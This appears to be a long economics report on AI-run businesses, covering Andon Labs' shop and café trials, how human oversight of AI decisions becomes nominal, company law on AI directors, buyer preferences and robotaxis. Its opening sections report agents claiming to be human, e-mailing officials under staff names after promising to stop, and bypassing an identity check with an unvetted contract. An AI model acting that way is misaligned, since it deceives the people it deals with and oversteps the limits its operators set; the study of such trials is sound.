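The best-documented trials come from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real money and businesses to run. It began with a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI shopkeeper named Claudius lost money in the first phase. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

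The second phase used newer models, and weeks with a loss became rare. Much of the improvement came from ordinary shopkeeping practices. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to stop Claudius from being too generous, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same underlying model and having many of the same blind spots. This is a real example of the weakness of copies described in *Organizing Intelligence*. An agent with its own job and tools, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful.

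People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and stepped in when the agents were about to do something foolish or illegal. For example, the agent Cash was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids. The customers were mostly colleagues who had grown tired of playing tricks on the agents. When reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* got their own machine, they manipulated its agent into giving away the entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

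In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and control of stock, prices, hiring and shifts. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 left. The AI alone had cost about $20,000.

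The true loss is probably larger than those figures suggest. The shop started with $100,000, took in $20,000 and had $60,000 left, so it spent $60,000. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. Rent and the AI bill together come to $57,500, which leaves only $2,500 for stock and wages. Andon Labs must therefore have paid some of the bills separately, unless the landlord waived some of the rent.

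Cheaper AI would not have saved the shop. Its sales averaged about $4,000 a month, so even with free computing, free stock and unpaid staff it could not have covered the rent. Too few people wanted its goods at the prices it asked. etailment reports that Luna priced a history of the atomic bomb at $48 when the normal price was $25. Slashdot describes a reporter's visit on a sunny weekday afternoon, when the shop was empty.

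Luna saved little on management, because its AI bill came to $4,000 a month, roughly what an American shop might pay a human manager. A busier shop could spread that bill over more sales, though the extra work might also make the agent cost more.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started in mid-April with a budget of about $21,000. By May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* notes that much of the spending went on one-off opening costs, so it was too early to judge. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the AI cost at least as much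 as the café took in.

Agents in these businesses make similar mistakes, losing track of what they did earlier. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, which an Andon Labs employee blamed on the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

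Agents also take the easiest route around an obstacle. Mona could not use Sweden's digital identity system, so it signed a three-year electricity contract, without comparing prices, with a supplier that did not require digital identification. It also e-mailed officials under the names of Andon Labs staff, and did so again after promising to stop, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*.

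Agents can also be too kind to make money. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made Claudius act like a friend to its customers. Luna let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, likes this kindness, but he told reporters that more ruthless models had made more profit in tests. This weakness may be easy to remove, because an owner who cared only about returns could choose a harsher model, though staff and customers would suffer for it.

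These trials are weak evidence about how AI-run firms will do. There are only a few, a company that studies AI failures set them up, and none included a comparable human-run business. A person running a gift shop on the same street at the same rent might also have lost money, as many new shopkeepers do. The models will also improve, as they did between the two phases of Project Vend. But the trials show that an agent can hire staff, find suppliers and obtain permits before it can choose products and prices well, which determines whether a shop covers its costs.

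More people may soon try handing a business over to AI agents. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for others to use Pion, the software it uses to run its own businesses. A few hundred AI-run firms in many trades would be a far better test than a gift shop and a café.

### What human-run firms gain from AI

AI-run firms are still too rare to study in large numbers, so the broader evidence comes from human-run firms that use AI. *Organizing Intelligence* reviews research finding that start-ups built around AI employ about 25 per cent fewer people than others founded at the same time and have fewer layers of management. In one experiment, individuals with AI produced work as good as that of two-person teams without it. Established firms that adopt AI seem to move people out of routine jobs without cutting their total staff.

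Smaller teams suggest lower costs only if the firms sell as much as their rivals, which staff counts don't measure. The start-ups may also be small because their founders chose businesses that need few people. Yotzov and colleagues, in a 2026 study that Imas and his co-authors cite, found that chatbot use had hardly changed earnings or hours across the economy. Most of that evidence predates AI agents that can carry out long tasks alone, so it is weak evidence of what firms could do with current systems.

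Profits could mislead even in a good study. If all the firms in a trade adopt AI, buyers will get most of the savings, and each firm will earn about what it earned before. In the model, every firm breaks even whether AI is useless or superhuman. A researcher comparing profits in such a trade would find no effect, although prices had fallen and a firm without AI could no longer survive. Market share, prices and closures would be better evidence because they would show whether firms without AI were becoming less competitive.

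The clearest sign of people losing work to cheaper AI comes from freelancing websites. After chatbots appeared, the number of jobs and the freelancers' earnings fell, and the remaining jobs tended to be more complex. Imas and his co-authors read this as support for their account of sudden replacement, since someone who works alone has no colleagues to make up for her weak points. But many clients probably used a chatbot to do the work themselves, in which case the freelancers didn't lose those customers to AI-run firms.

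## When a firm that uses AI stops being run by people

A human-run firm that adopts AI can become AI-run without closing, changing hands or losing a director. It might start by letting software set its prices, because the software is faster than the sales team. Since orders depend on prices, the software might then take over purchasing. Next it might take over hiring, since it can forecast how much work is coming, and finally the choice of what to sell. If every firm in a trade did this, human-run firms would disappear from it, but the statistics on closures would not record the change. Even if selection needs new firms to enter the market, as Penrose argued, a lack of new firms would not prevent this, because the existing firms would become AI-run.

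### Five criteria applied to a wholesaler

Five questions help to decide whether people still run a firm: who proposes decisions, who can refuse them, how often anyone does, whether the person who can refuse a decision understands it, and whether the firm could run for a month without the AI.

Suppose a wholesaler that sells 6,000 kinds of bathroom fittings to plumbers buys an AI system and gives it more work every two years. In year 1 the system suggests prices each Monday, and the sales manager changes a quarter of them. By year 3 it sets the prices itself and drafts orders to manufacturers, and a buyer rejects 1 order in 20. By year 5 it also sends the orders and chooses whom to hire. The three directors review a list of its larger decisions each month, and last year they rejected 3 of 900. The sales manager and the buyer have left, and nobody has replaced them. By year 7 the system also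 proposes which products to drop and where to open a warehouse, and the board has approved every proposal.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | People, except on prices | AI on prices and orders | AI on all but strategy | AI |
| Who can refuse? | Sales manager, directors | Buyer, directors | Directors | Directors |
| Share refused | 25% of prices | 5% of orders | 0.3% of listed decisions | None |
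| Does the refuser understand? | Yes | Mostly | Seldom | No |
| A month without the AI? | Yes | Yes, at a lower profit | No | No |

The wholesaler is human-run in year 1 and AI-run in year 7. In year 3 it is still human-run, because people choose the staff, products and investments, and the buyer knows enough about taps to have reasons for rejecting an order. Year 5 is harder to classify. The directors decide what to sell and where to invest, but they could not price or restock the products themselves, so when they reject a decision they have little to replace it with. The firm is then AI-run in everything except strategy, even though its board still rejects some decisions.

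Each criterion would misclassify some firms if used alone. The boards of large companies seldom write the plans they vote on, yet those companies are human-run because human managers write the plans. The directors' right to refuse is the same in year 7 as in year 1. A refusal rate of zero could mean that the board is inattentive or that the proposals are good, and slipping in a proposal with a serious fault would test whether anyone stops it. The test of understanding can't require expertise, since an airline's directors know little about turbine blades. A fairer standard is whether a director could name a fact that would have changed her vote.

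Most firms would also fail to last a month without electricity, and nobody thinks the power company runs them. So the month's test should leave the computers on and remove only the system's decisions. Even then, a firm that wants to pass has to keep its people in practice, which may be expensive. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), staff gain skill from cases that they work themselves and the AI would have got wrong, and lose skill on cases they leave to it. If π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting, skill holds steady when staff work a share of cases equal to

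h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If people learn and forget at the same speed, they must handle 67 per cent of cases themselves when the AI fails half the time, 91 per cent when it fails one time in ten, and 99 per cent when it fails one time in a hundred. *The Institutional Window* puts the share above nine in ten using its estimates for radiology. Few firms would buy an AI system and still have people do nine-tenths of the work.

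The assumption about learning is harsh, because a manager who sets a price and watches sales learns something even if the AI would have chosen the same price. If managers learned half as much from such cases as from the AI's failures, the share would level off at about two-thirds for a nearly perfect AI, which is still a lot of work for a firm to do twice.

### Why approval becomes nominal

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters review nearly 8,000 résumés with AI systems of different quality. According to Collins in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those whose AI was right only 75 per cent of the time stayed more alert and got better at the work. The wholesaler's directors have more at stake than recruiters in an experiment, so they might stay alert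 for longer.

People also refuse good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a fact-checking experiment. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, yet they gave its predictions too little weight because they overrated their own judgement. A high refusal rate may therefore reflect only overconfidence. The best arrangement in the experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leave the rest to people. Showing people the AI's prediction and letting them decide brought almost no benefit. A firm that acted on this finding would hand many decisions to the AI outright, and its directors would have good evidence for doing so.

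Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argued in 2025 that paying people to oversee AI attentively also gets more expensive as the AI gets more reliable. Suppose the wholesaler employs a reviewer to check the AI's orders. A careful check catches any error but takes effort that she values at £1, and an error she misses costs the firm £5,000. The firm can see whether an order was right but not whether she checked it, so it pays her a bonus for each correct order. If the AI gets 1 order in 10 wrong, checking raises her chance of a bonus only from 90% to 100%, so the bonus must be at least £10 to make the effort worthwhile.

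| AI's error rate | Average loss a check prevents | Bonus needed per correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | £500 | £10 |
| 1 in 100 | £50 | £100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £5 | £1,000 |

Once errors are rarer than about 1 in 71, the bonus costs the firm more than the errors would, so the firm does better to stop paying for checks. But a check is still worth the reviewer's £1 of effort until errors are rarer than 1 in 5,000, so between those two rates the firm drops checks that are worth doing.

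In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that if pay depends only on whether the output is correct, no bonus scheme can sustain effort at a bounded cost as the AI's error rate falls towards zero. Payments in their model cannot be negative, so the firm cannot fine a reviewer for missing an error.

They also propose planting deliberate errors as a remedy. If the wholesaler corrupted 2 per cent of its orders and paid the reviewer £50 for each planted error she caught, checking would be worth £1 an order to her whatever the AI's real error rate. The planted errors have to look like natural ones, and the firm has to know the right answer, so the remedy could be used for an order of taps but not for a decision to open a warehouse, where nobody knows the right answer.

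Firms may choose to keep people in charge. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, lists delaying adoption and choosing a less reliable system that keeps staff engaged as rational responses, along with relying entirely on AI. In Athey, Bryan and Gans's model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, an employer that needs its staff to make an effort is more likely to give them the final say and to spend less on making its AI reliable. Both are reasons for some firms to stay human-run even if they have no sentimental preference for it. These reasons no longer apply if an AI system becomes good enough that the employer doesn't need the staff's effort.

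An owner who checks her own firm's orders bears the £5,000 loss herself, so she needs no bonus and would keep checking until errors were rarer than 1 in 5,000. Pay becomes a problem in large firms because most overseers there do not own what they oversee.

### Ownership without control

Shareholders lost control of many large American companies while keeping their votes. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined who could in practice choose the directors of the 200 largest American companies outside finance. They concluded that managers controlled 44 per cent of the companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad owned about a third of one per cent of its shares. Companies had sold shares to more and more people, and a small shareholder had little reason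 to study the accounts. Most who voted signed a form that let the managers' nominees vote for them, so the managers in effect chose the board that supervised them.

The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin objected in 1974 that Berle and Means had firm evidence for only about half of the companies they put under management control. The mechanism they described doesn't depend on the count, and it closely resembles the case of the wholesaler's board in year 7. The people with the right to decide keep that right but stop using it, because each use takes more attention than it seems to be worth.

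Berle and Means treated control as the power to choose the directors. By a similar test, the wholesaler's directors are still in control, since they can cancel the AI system and buy another. That power could matter a great deal if the system served them badly. But if they replace one AI system with another, the firm is still run by AI, just as a shareholder who votes out a board does not start running the company.

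Shareholders were also able to reverse their loss of control. In the 1980s, investors bought enough shares in some companies to replace the managers, which they could do because there were other managers to hire. An owner who wanted people to run the wholesaler again would need someone able to price 6,000 fittings, and there might be nobody to hire if the whole trade had stopped training such people.

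### What the law requires

Company law in the United States is mostly state law, and many of the largest companies incorporate in Delaware. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, and British law requires at least one. Delaware also lets a board direct the business without managing it day to day, subject to the directors' duties to shareholders. The wholesaler would satisfy both natural-person rules in year 7 with the same three directors it had in year 1.

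The Delaware rule covers corporations but not limited liability companies (LLCs), which need not have a board. Law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 and 2015 that an LLC could operate with no human in charge. A founder would set up an LLC whose operating agreement commits it to following an AI system's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. The company could still own property and sign contracts, so the system could in practice do these things through the company without being a legal person itself. The founder's withdrawal is the weakest step, because an LLC with no members generally dissolves, at least in Delaware, unless someone joins it. Two LLCs that were each other's only members might avoid this problem, if a court accepted the arrangement.

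In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki agreed that existing company law could accommodate such businesses, and he expected criminals to use them eagerly. He doubted that states would change the law to prevent this, because they compete for company registration fees. These entities need no human owners, unlike the A-corp in *How to Count AIs*.

Legislators in several states have tried to keep AI systems out of company posts. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. The bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists no vote.

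A similar bill in Missouri died in May 2025, according to the tracking site BillTrack50, and Senator Joe Nicola sponsored another in 2026. The committee version of the 2026 bill, the Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1012*, went further than Ohio's by also barring firms from giving AI systems final authority over matters that need fiduciary judgement, such as approving large transactions. This would have covered some of what the wholesaler does in year 7, although a board that signed every approval could have claimed that it held the final authority. The version that reached the Senate floor barred AI systems only from posts that carry final authority, such as chief executive or director, according to the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2026).

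The Senate passed the bill on 6 May, and a House committee voted it down six days later, according to the tracking site FastDemocracy. The vote is poor evidence of what legislators think about AI directors, because the bill also regulated chatbots and election advertising, and the opponents quoted in the Columbia Missourian complained about its breadth and drafting errors.

Tennessee passed a law in April 2026 that its sponsors justified partly by companies' interest in AI chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The FastDemocracy summary of the act describes only one change, which excludes AI systems and machines from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. This bars an AI system from any post that the code reserves for a person, but directors can still do whatever an AI system recommends.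 Idaho, North Dakota and Utah had already passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

A rule requiring human directors guarantees that shareholders, creditors and prosecutors have a person to pursue. It also leaves people with the legal power to reject an AI's decisions, so an uneasy board could take back decision-making without waiting for a change in the law. The rule can't make directors use that power or keep the skill to use it well, and a founder can comply by paying a nominee to sign.

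Missouri's floor version would also have required licensed professionals who used AI to exercise independent judgement and keep the final say, or face discipline. Such a rule might add two hours of a qualified person's time for each client of the AI-run accountancy practice. At £60 an hour, that would raise the practice's cost per client, with 300 clients, from £233 to £353. The partners' practice, with its 200 clients, spent £750 on each. The AI-run practice could obey the rule in good faith and still undersell the partners, and its AI system would still choose the fees, the clients and the staff.

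## What buyers choose between human and AI suppliers

An AI-run accountancy practice that charges less than a human-run one still has to win over its rival's clients, some of whom may want people to prepare their accounts. The strength of that preference is reflected in their willingness to pay, the most a buyer would pay for a product. A client who would pay £300 a year more for accounts prepared by people loses nothing by staying with the human-run practice at £900 when the AI-run one charges £600. So the second step of the argument, in which buyers switch, depends on how large such premiums are and how many buyers would pay them.

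### A market for computer games

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market for computer games between July and September 2026 to measure such premiums with real money. They recruited 1,025 Americans online. Of these, 296 amateurs designed games and then bought one another's. Another 180 people, who were game developers, graphic designers and content creators, only designed games, and the remaining 549 only bought them.

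Each designer started with a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Tetris, and had three rounds of messages to tell an AI coding agent how to improve it. Designers could test the game between rounds. In the competing method, a language model wrote a single message redesigning the same game, and the same coding agent carried it out. Conlon and Schwardmann deliberately handicapped the model by not letting it play or revise the result.

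Buyers tried each new game and the plain game it was based on, then named the most they would pay to play the new one for at least a minute. A spinner picked a random price between zero and one dollar. If the price was below a buyer's figure, she paid that price and played the new game. Otherwise she paid nothing and played the plain one. Naming a false figure could not lower the price, but it could make her pay more than she thought the game was worth or miss one she thought was worth the price.

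In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for a game that the AI had designed alone and 37 cents for one that a person had designed. People who only bought games rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but below the AI's, which they found more fun, polished and creative. Conlon and Schwardmann found no group of brilliant human-designed games that the AI could not match, even though hundreds of different people had designed games and the model had only repeated one prompt.

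They suggest the AI won partly by having more ideas. Its single message averaged 235 words, while the professionals wrote 89 words per game over three rounds and the amateurs 60. Before reading the AI's proposal, amateur designers expected its game to sell for 9 cents less than theirs, and professionals expected 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read it.

Some buyers saw labels showing whether a person or an AI had designed each game, and others did not. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for people's games without labels and 6.0 cents more with them, and the change in the premium could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). Buyers had noticed the labels, since they remembered them correctly for 93 per cent of games. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either. Buyers without labels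 could not tell the two kinds apart, and gave the AI's games a 59 per cent chance of being human-designed and the human games 58 per cent.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest preference for people. The p-value implies that a label could plausibly have been worth anything from about 5 cents against the human designers to about 7 cents in their favour. In the first study alone, the AI's premium was 11.8 cents without labels and 7.5 cents with them. The difference may be due to luck, or to some solidarity among participants who had just designed games themselves. But 7 cents is only about a fifth of what a human-designed game fetched. A fifth of the £600 accountancy fee is £120, which is less than the £300 the partners need.

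The games were cheap, and buyers played them for about a minute. Nobody chose one as a present or knew its maker. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to hold for creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about markets with stars, such as music and books. The human designers also used AI to write all the code, so the study didn't measure what buyers would pay for a game programmed by hand. This last limit matters less for the argument about firms, because the two kinds of game differed in who made the design decisions, much as a human-run firm that uses AI differs from an AI-run one.

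The prices did not reflect what the designers lost. Four in five were at least moderately proud of their games, and on average the amateurs would have paid 41 cents to do the design task rather than skip it. After watching the AI design a game, people made better games themselves but were slightly less proud of them.

### Robotaxi fares and market share

Riders in San Francisco choose between human and AI drivers with more money at stake. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, competes there with Uber and Lyft, whose drivers are people. Obi, a fare-comparison app, studied the city's prices twice. CleanTechnica published the averages for spring 2025, and Axios published those for the following winter in *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times*.

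| | 25 March to 25 April 2025 | Late November 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Waymo's extra cost over Uber | 31% | 13% |
| Waymo's extra cost over Lyft | 41% | 27% |

Waymo's riders therefore paid more to go without a driver. The gap narrowed because Waymo's average fare fell while its rivals' rose, though the winter study also covered the South Bay and the holiday season. These are quoted fares, which exclude tips, and many riders tip human drivers. In the winter, an Uber rider who tipped 13 per cent would have paid as much as a Waymo rider.

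The Economist's article *Way more* (2025) suggests why people pay extra for driverless taxis. The cars are slower because they follow traffic rules that human drivers often break, but they are comfortable and usually clean, and passengers can sit in silence without risking an awkward conversation. A human driver may therefore lower the value of the ride for some buyers.

Tesla's robotaxi rides were far cheaper in the winter, at $8.17 on average, but that price is weak evidence of what an AI driver costs, because the cars still carried a human safety monitor and Axios thinks Tesla was probably subsidising the rides. Tesla had about 156 cars to Waymo's 1,000, and its customers waited longer.

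Two years after its 2021 launch in San Francisco, Waymo took about 1 per cent of ride-hailing spending there, according to Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025*, which draws on card payments. In early January 2025 it took over 14 per cent. Uber's share had fallen from 63 per cent at the end of 2023 to under 55 per cent, and Lyft's from 35 to 31 per cent. If the ratio of Waymo's share to its competitors' combined share had kept growing at the same rate, Waymo would have had around 70 per cent of the market by June 2026.

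Waymo had about 15 per cent of ride-hailing spending in its service area, according to the market research company YipitData, which works from e-mailed receipts. *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, gives 16 per cent for January 2026. Since Waymo charges more per ride, 15 per cent of spending would be about 13 per cent of rides at the winter fares. In spring 2025, YipitData had put Waymo's share at 27 per cent, ahead of Lyft, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). The drop does not prove that riders went back to human drivers, because YipitData counts rides that start and end inside Waymo's service area, which has expanded into places where fewer people use Waymo.

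Waymo was still growing in late 2026, but more slowly than before. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million rides in California in September, 50 per cent more than a year before, though weekly rides were only about 8 per cent above their April peak. Between July and September, Waymo's cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. One possible reason Hubbard lists is that the fleet has outgrown demand. If so, rider demand rather than the supply of cars now limits Waymo's share.

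Many Waymo rides don't replace an Uber ride. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) reports that Uber trips fell by 13.8 per cent in a year among people who took up Waymo, and by 13.2 per cent among Uber customers in the same cities who never tried it. The new Waymo users took more rides in total. Only 268 people were in this group, and they were unusually heavy users, so later adopters may behave differently.

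### What happened to the drivers

Human drivers in San Francisco faced their first year of serious competition from robotaxis between July 2024 and July 2025. Their hourly pay fell by 6.9 per cent over that period, while pay nationwide rose by 1 per cent, according to Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?*. Gridwise collects data from drivers for several ride-hailing and delivery services. In January 2026, it also reported that trips per hour were falling about twice as fast in five cities with robotaxis as in the country as a whole.

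Results for San Francisco drivers look better over a longer period. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares spring 2024 with spring 2026. Drivers' quarterly earnings there rose 16 per cent, while the median fare stayed at $16.95. The amount the platforms kept from a typical trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64. Uber and Lyft may have accepted a smaller cut to keep drivers and riders in the city where Waymo competed with them most, although Gridwise cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these markets.

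The platforms' percentage cut fell by 3.3 per cent in Los Angeles, against 46.3 per cent in San Francisco. Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise figures reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Two cities are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison suggests that competition from AI can hurt a firm's margins, its workers or both. In Atlanta, a drivers' union reports lower pay and longer waits, and wants the city to charge 50 cents to a dollar per robotaxi ride to fund retraining, according to *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (Axios, 2026).

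Gad Allon, a Wharton professor quoted by Știrile ProTV, expects longer gaps between fares, shorter hours and drivers who stop logging on. Mass redundancies are unlikely to be the first sign of harm, because most drivers choose their own hours.

Robotaxis replace drivers, not the people who run the firm. People at Waymo decide where it operates and how many cars it buys, so it is human-run by the definition used here, like the car plant full of robots. Uber could also replace its drivers and remain human-run. It has a strong reason to do so, since it paid drivers $20.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The robotaxi evidence therefore bears on what buyers want from the person who serves them, but not on whether they mind who makes the decisions at head office, which most passengers never see.

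### Evidence that buyers avoid AI

Other buyers have turned away from AI when they learned they were dealing with it. In a field experiment that the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company made sales calls to about 6,200 customers. When customers were not told that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as much as skilled staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers became curt and thought it less knowledgeable, although its script had not changed.

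People also say they want to know when something was made by AI. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that the streaming service Deezer published in November 2025, 80 per cent wanted clear labels on AI-generated music, and 97 per cent failed a listening test that asked them to tell it from human music. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, found in a six-country survey the same year that 62 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by people and 12 per cent with news made entirely by AI. In a 2023 experiment, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues attached "human" and "AI" labels at random to pictures that were all AI-generated, and people liked those with the human label more.

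The evidence from advertising is more mixed. Many people online mocked Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas advert in 2024, but System1, a company that tests adverts on panels of viewers, gave it close to its highest score. The people who complain about an advert are a small and unrepresentative part of its audience.

Some producers hope to turn the dislike of AI into sales. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. The mark lets readers identify human-written books, which they cannot do on their own, but it earns the writer more only if readers value human authorship. In the games experiment the equivalent label was worth little or nothing. Novels may be different, because readers often follow an author for years.

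Some companies have also gone back to human staff after introducing AI. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna began recruiting agents again but kept the assistant. Also in 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 call centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, and apologised to the staff. People ran both firms throughout, and both cases suggest that customers were impatient with poor service more than they preferred dealing with a person. A better bot might remove the reason for the reversals.

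### Why stated and actual choices differ

A survey about AI music focuses people on a song's origin, and they give up nothing by stating a preference. Someone choosing what to play while cooking has other things in mind, and if she cannot hear the difference, she cannot act on her preference unless someone labels the track. Some survey answers may also express a citizen preference, meaning what a person wants for society as a whole. For example, a listener can sincerely want musicians to earn a living and still play whatever comes next.

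Surveys also include people who will never buy, but a new supplier needs only a minority of buyers. In early 2025, the motoring organisation AAA found that about six in ten American drivers would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. At the time, Waymo was taking more than a tenth of San Francisco's ride-hailing spending while charging higher fares. Likewise, a human-run firm can survive after most buyers have switched to AI if enough stay with it to cover its costs.

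Timing, rather than anything above, probably explains why real customers abandoned the chatbot on the telephone while real buyers paid more for the AI's games. Buyers had already played a game when they named their price, so they learned nothing more about its quality from a label. The people on the telephone had heard only a greeting, so they had little to judge by except the word "chatbot", which they probably took as a sign of poor quality.

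### Which products favour human suppliers

Human suppliers are safest where buyers care who made a product for reasons unrelated to quality. The marketing researchers Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, in a 2021 study that Conlon and Schwardmann cite, found that people prefer human to robotic labour more strongly when a product has symbolic value, for example because it expresses who they are. Exclusive human-made art is an extreme case. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between a producer and a buyer might also bring out a preference that their labels did not. Human suppliers are in a much weaker position where buyers find contact a chore, as some taxi passengers seem to. Software that shops for people would weaken human suppliers' position further unless its owner set it to look for them.

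Human suppliers have an advantage where quality is hard to judge in advance, but it may not last. A client of the accountants cannot tell whether her accounts are right until the tax office asks about them. Suppose she thinks the AI-run practice is 10 percentage points more likely to leave her with a £4,000 penalty. By her estimate, that risk costs £400 on average, so she would not switch to save £300. If three friends then use the AI-run practice for several years without trouble and she lowers her estimate to 5 points, the risk costs £200 and she switches.

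A client who stays because she likes the partners would not be swayed by her friends' experience. At a fee of £900, the partners need 167 clients to survive. They could survive with fewer if those who stayed would pay more, but with 100 loyal clients they would have to charge £1,500, two and a half times the AI-run practice's fee.

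## The handloom weavers and the power loom

Unlike the partners in the accountancy example, the cotton weavers of early nineteenth-century Britain could not appeal to their customers, because they never met the people who wore their cloth. Most of them worked at home on handlooms for merchants called manufacturers, who supplied the yarn, paid for each finished piece and sold it on. Between about 1820 and 1850, mills with steam-driven power looms took nearly all of this work. The episode is good evidence of how fast a cheaper method spreads, how the people it displaces respond, and whose choices displace them. It doesn't show whether buyers mind AI systems making a firm's decisions, because people ran the mills.

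### A trade that cheap yarn created

Duncan Bythell points out in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969) that cotton handweavers did not exist as a group before the 1770s and had effectively disappeared by the late 1840s. Hand spinners struggled to make cotton yarn strong enough for the warp, the threads that run the length of the cloth, so weavers usually combined cotton with a linen warp. Richard Arkwright's water frame, a spinning machine, solved this problem. The law also banned all-cotton cloth, which had come from India, until Arkwright persuaded Parliament to allow it in 1774.

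Spinning mills soon produced more yarn than the existing weavers could use, so pay for weaving rose. William Radcliffe, a manufacturer in Stockport, recalled his neighbours turning barns and cart-houses into loom-shops, in a passage reprinted by the Modern History Sourcebook. Farmers had to raise wages to keep their labourers, according to William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Robert Allen (2017) estimates that weavers earned on average 93 per cent more between 1793 and 1817 than they would have at their 1770s rate, which was about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage.

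The same spinning machines had destroyed the work that women across England did at home, so many weavers' households gained through the man's work but lost through the woman's.

### How a slow machine became cheaper

Edmund Cartwright built a power loom in the 1780s, spent about £30,000 on it and never made it profitable. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful design in 1802. Averaged over the working day, his loom laid 35 threads a minute across the warp, while a good hand weaver laid 65.

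Horrocks's loom could still compete because a mill ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, while a weaver at home worked about nine and a half. Mills also hired women, who cost less than hand weavers. From 1803, a new machine stiffened the warp with flour paste before it went on the loom. This prevented so many stoppages that one woman with an assistant could mind two looms.

Allen calculates the costs of a 100-loom mill making a standard printing cloth in 29-yard pieces. Between 1800 and 1817 a piece sold for about 300 pence. At that price, a mill with the new machine broke even if its looms laid 33 threads a minute. At about 70 threads, a speed that looms reached around 1820, it could break even at 245 pence. Yarn cost 189 pence either way, so roughly doubling the loom's speed halved the other costs, from 111 pence to 56.

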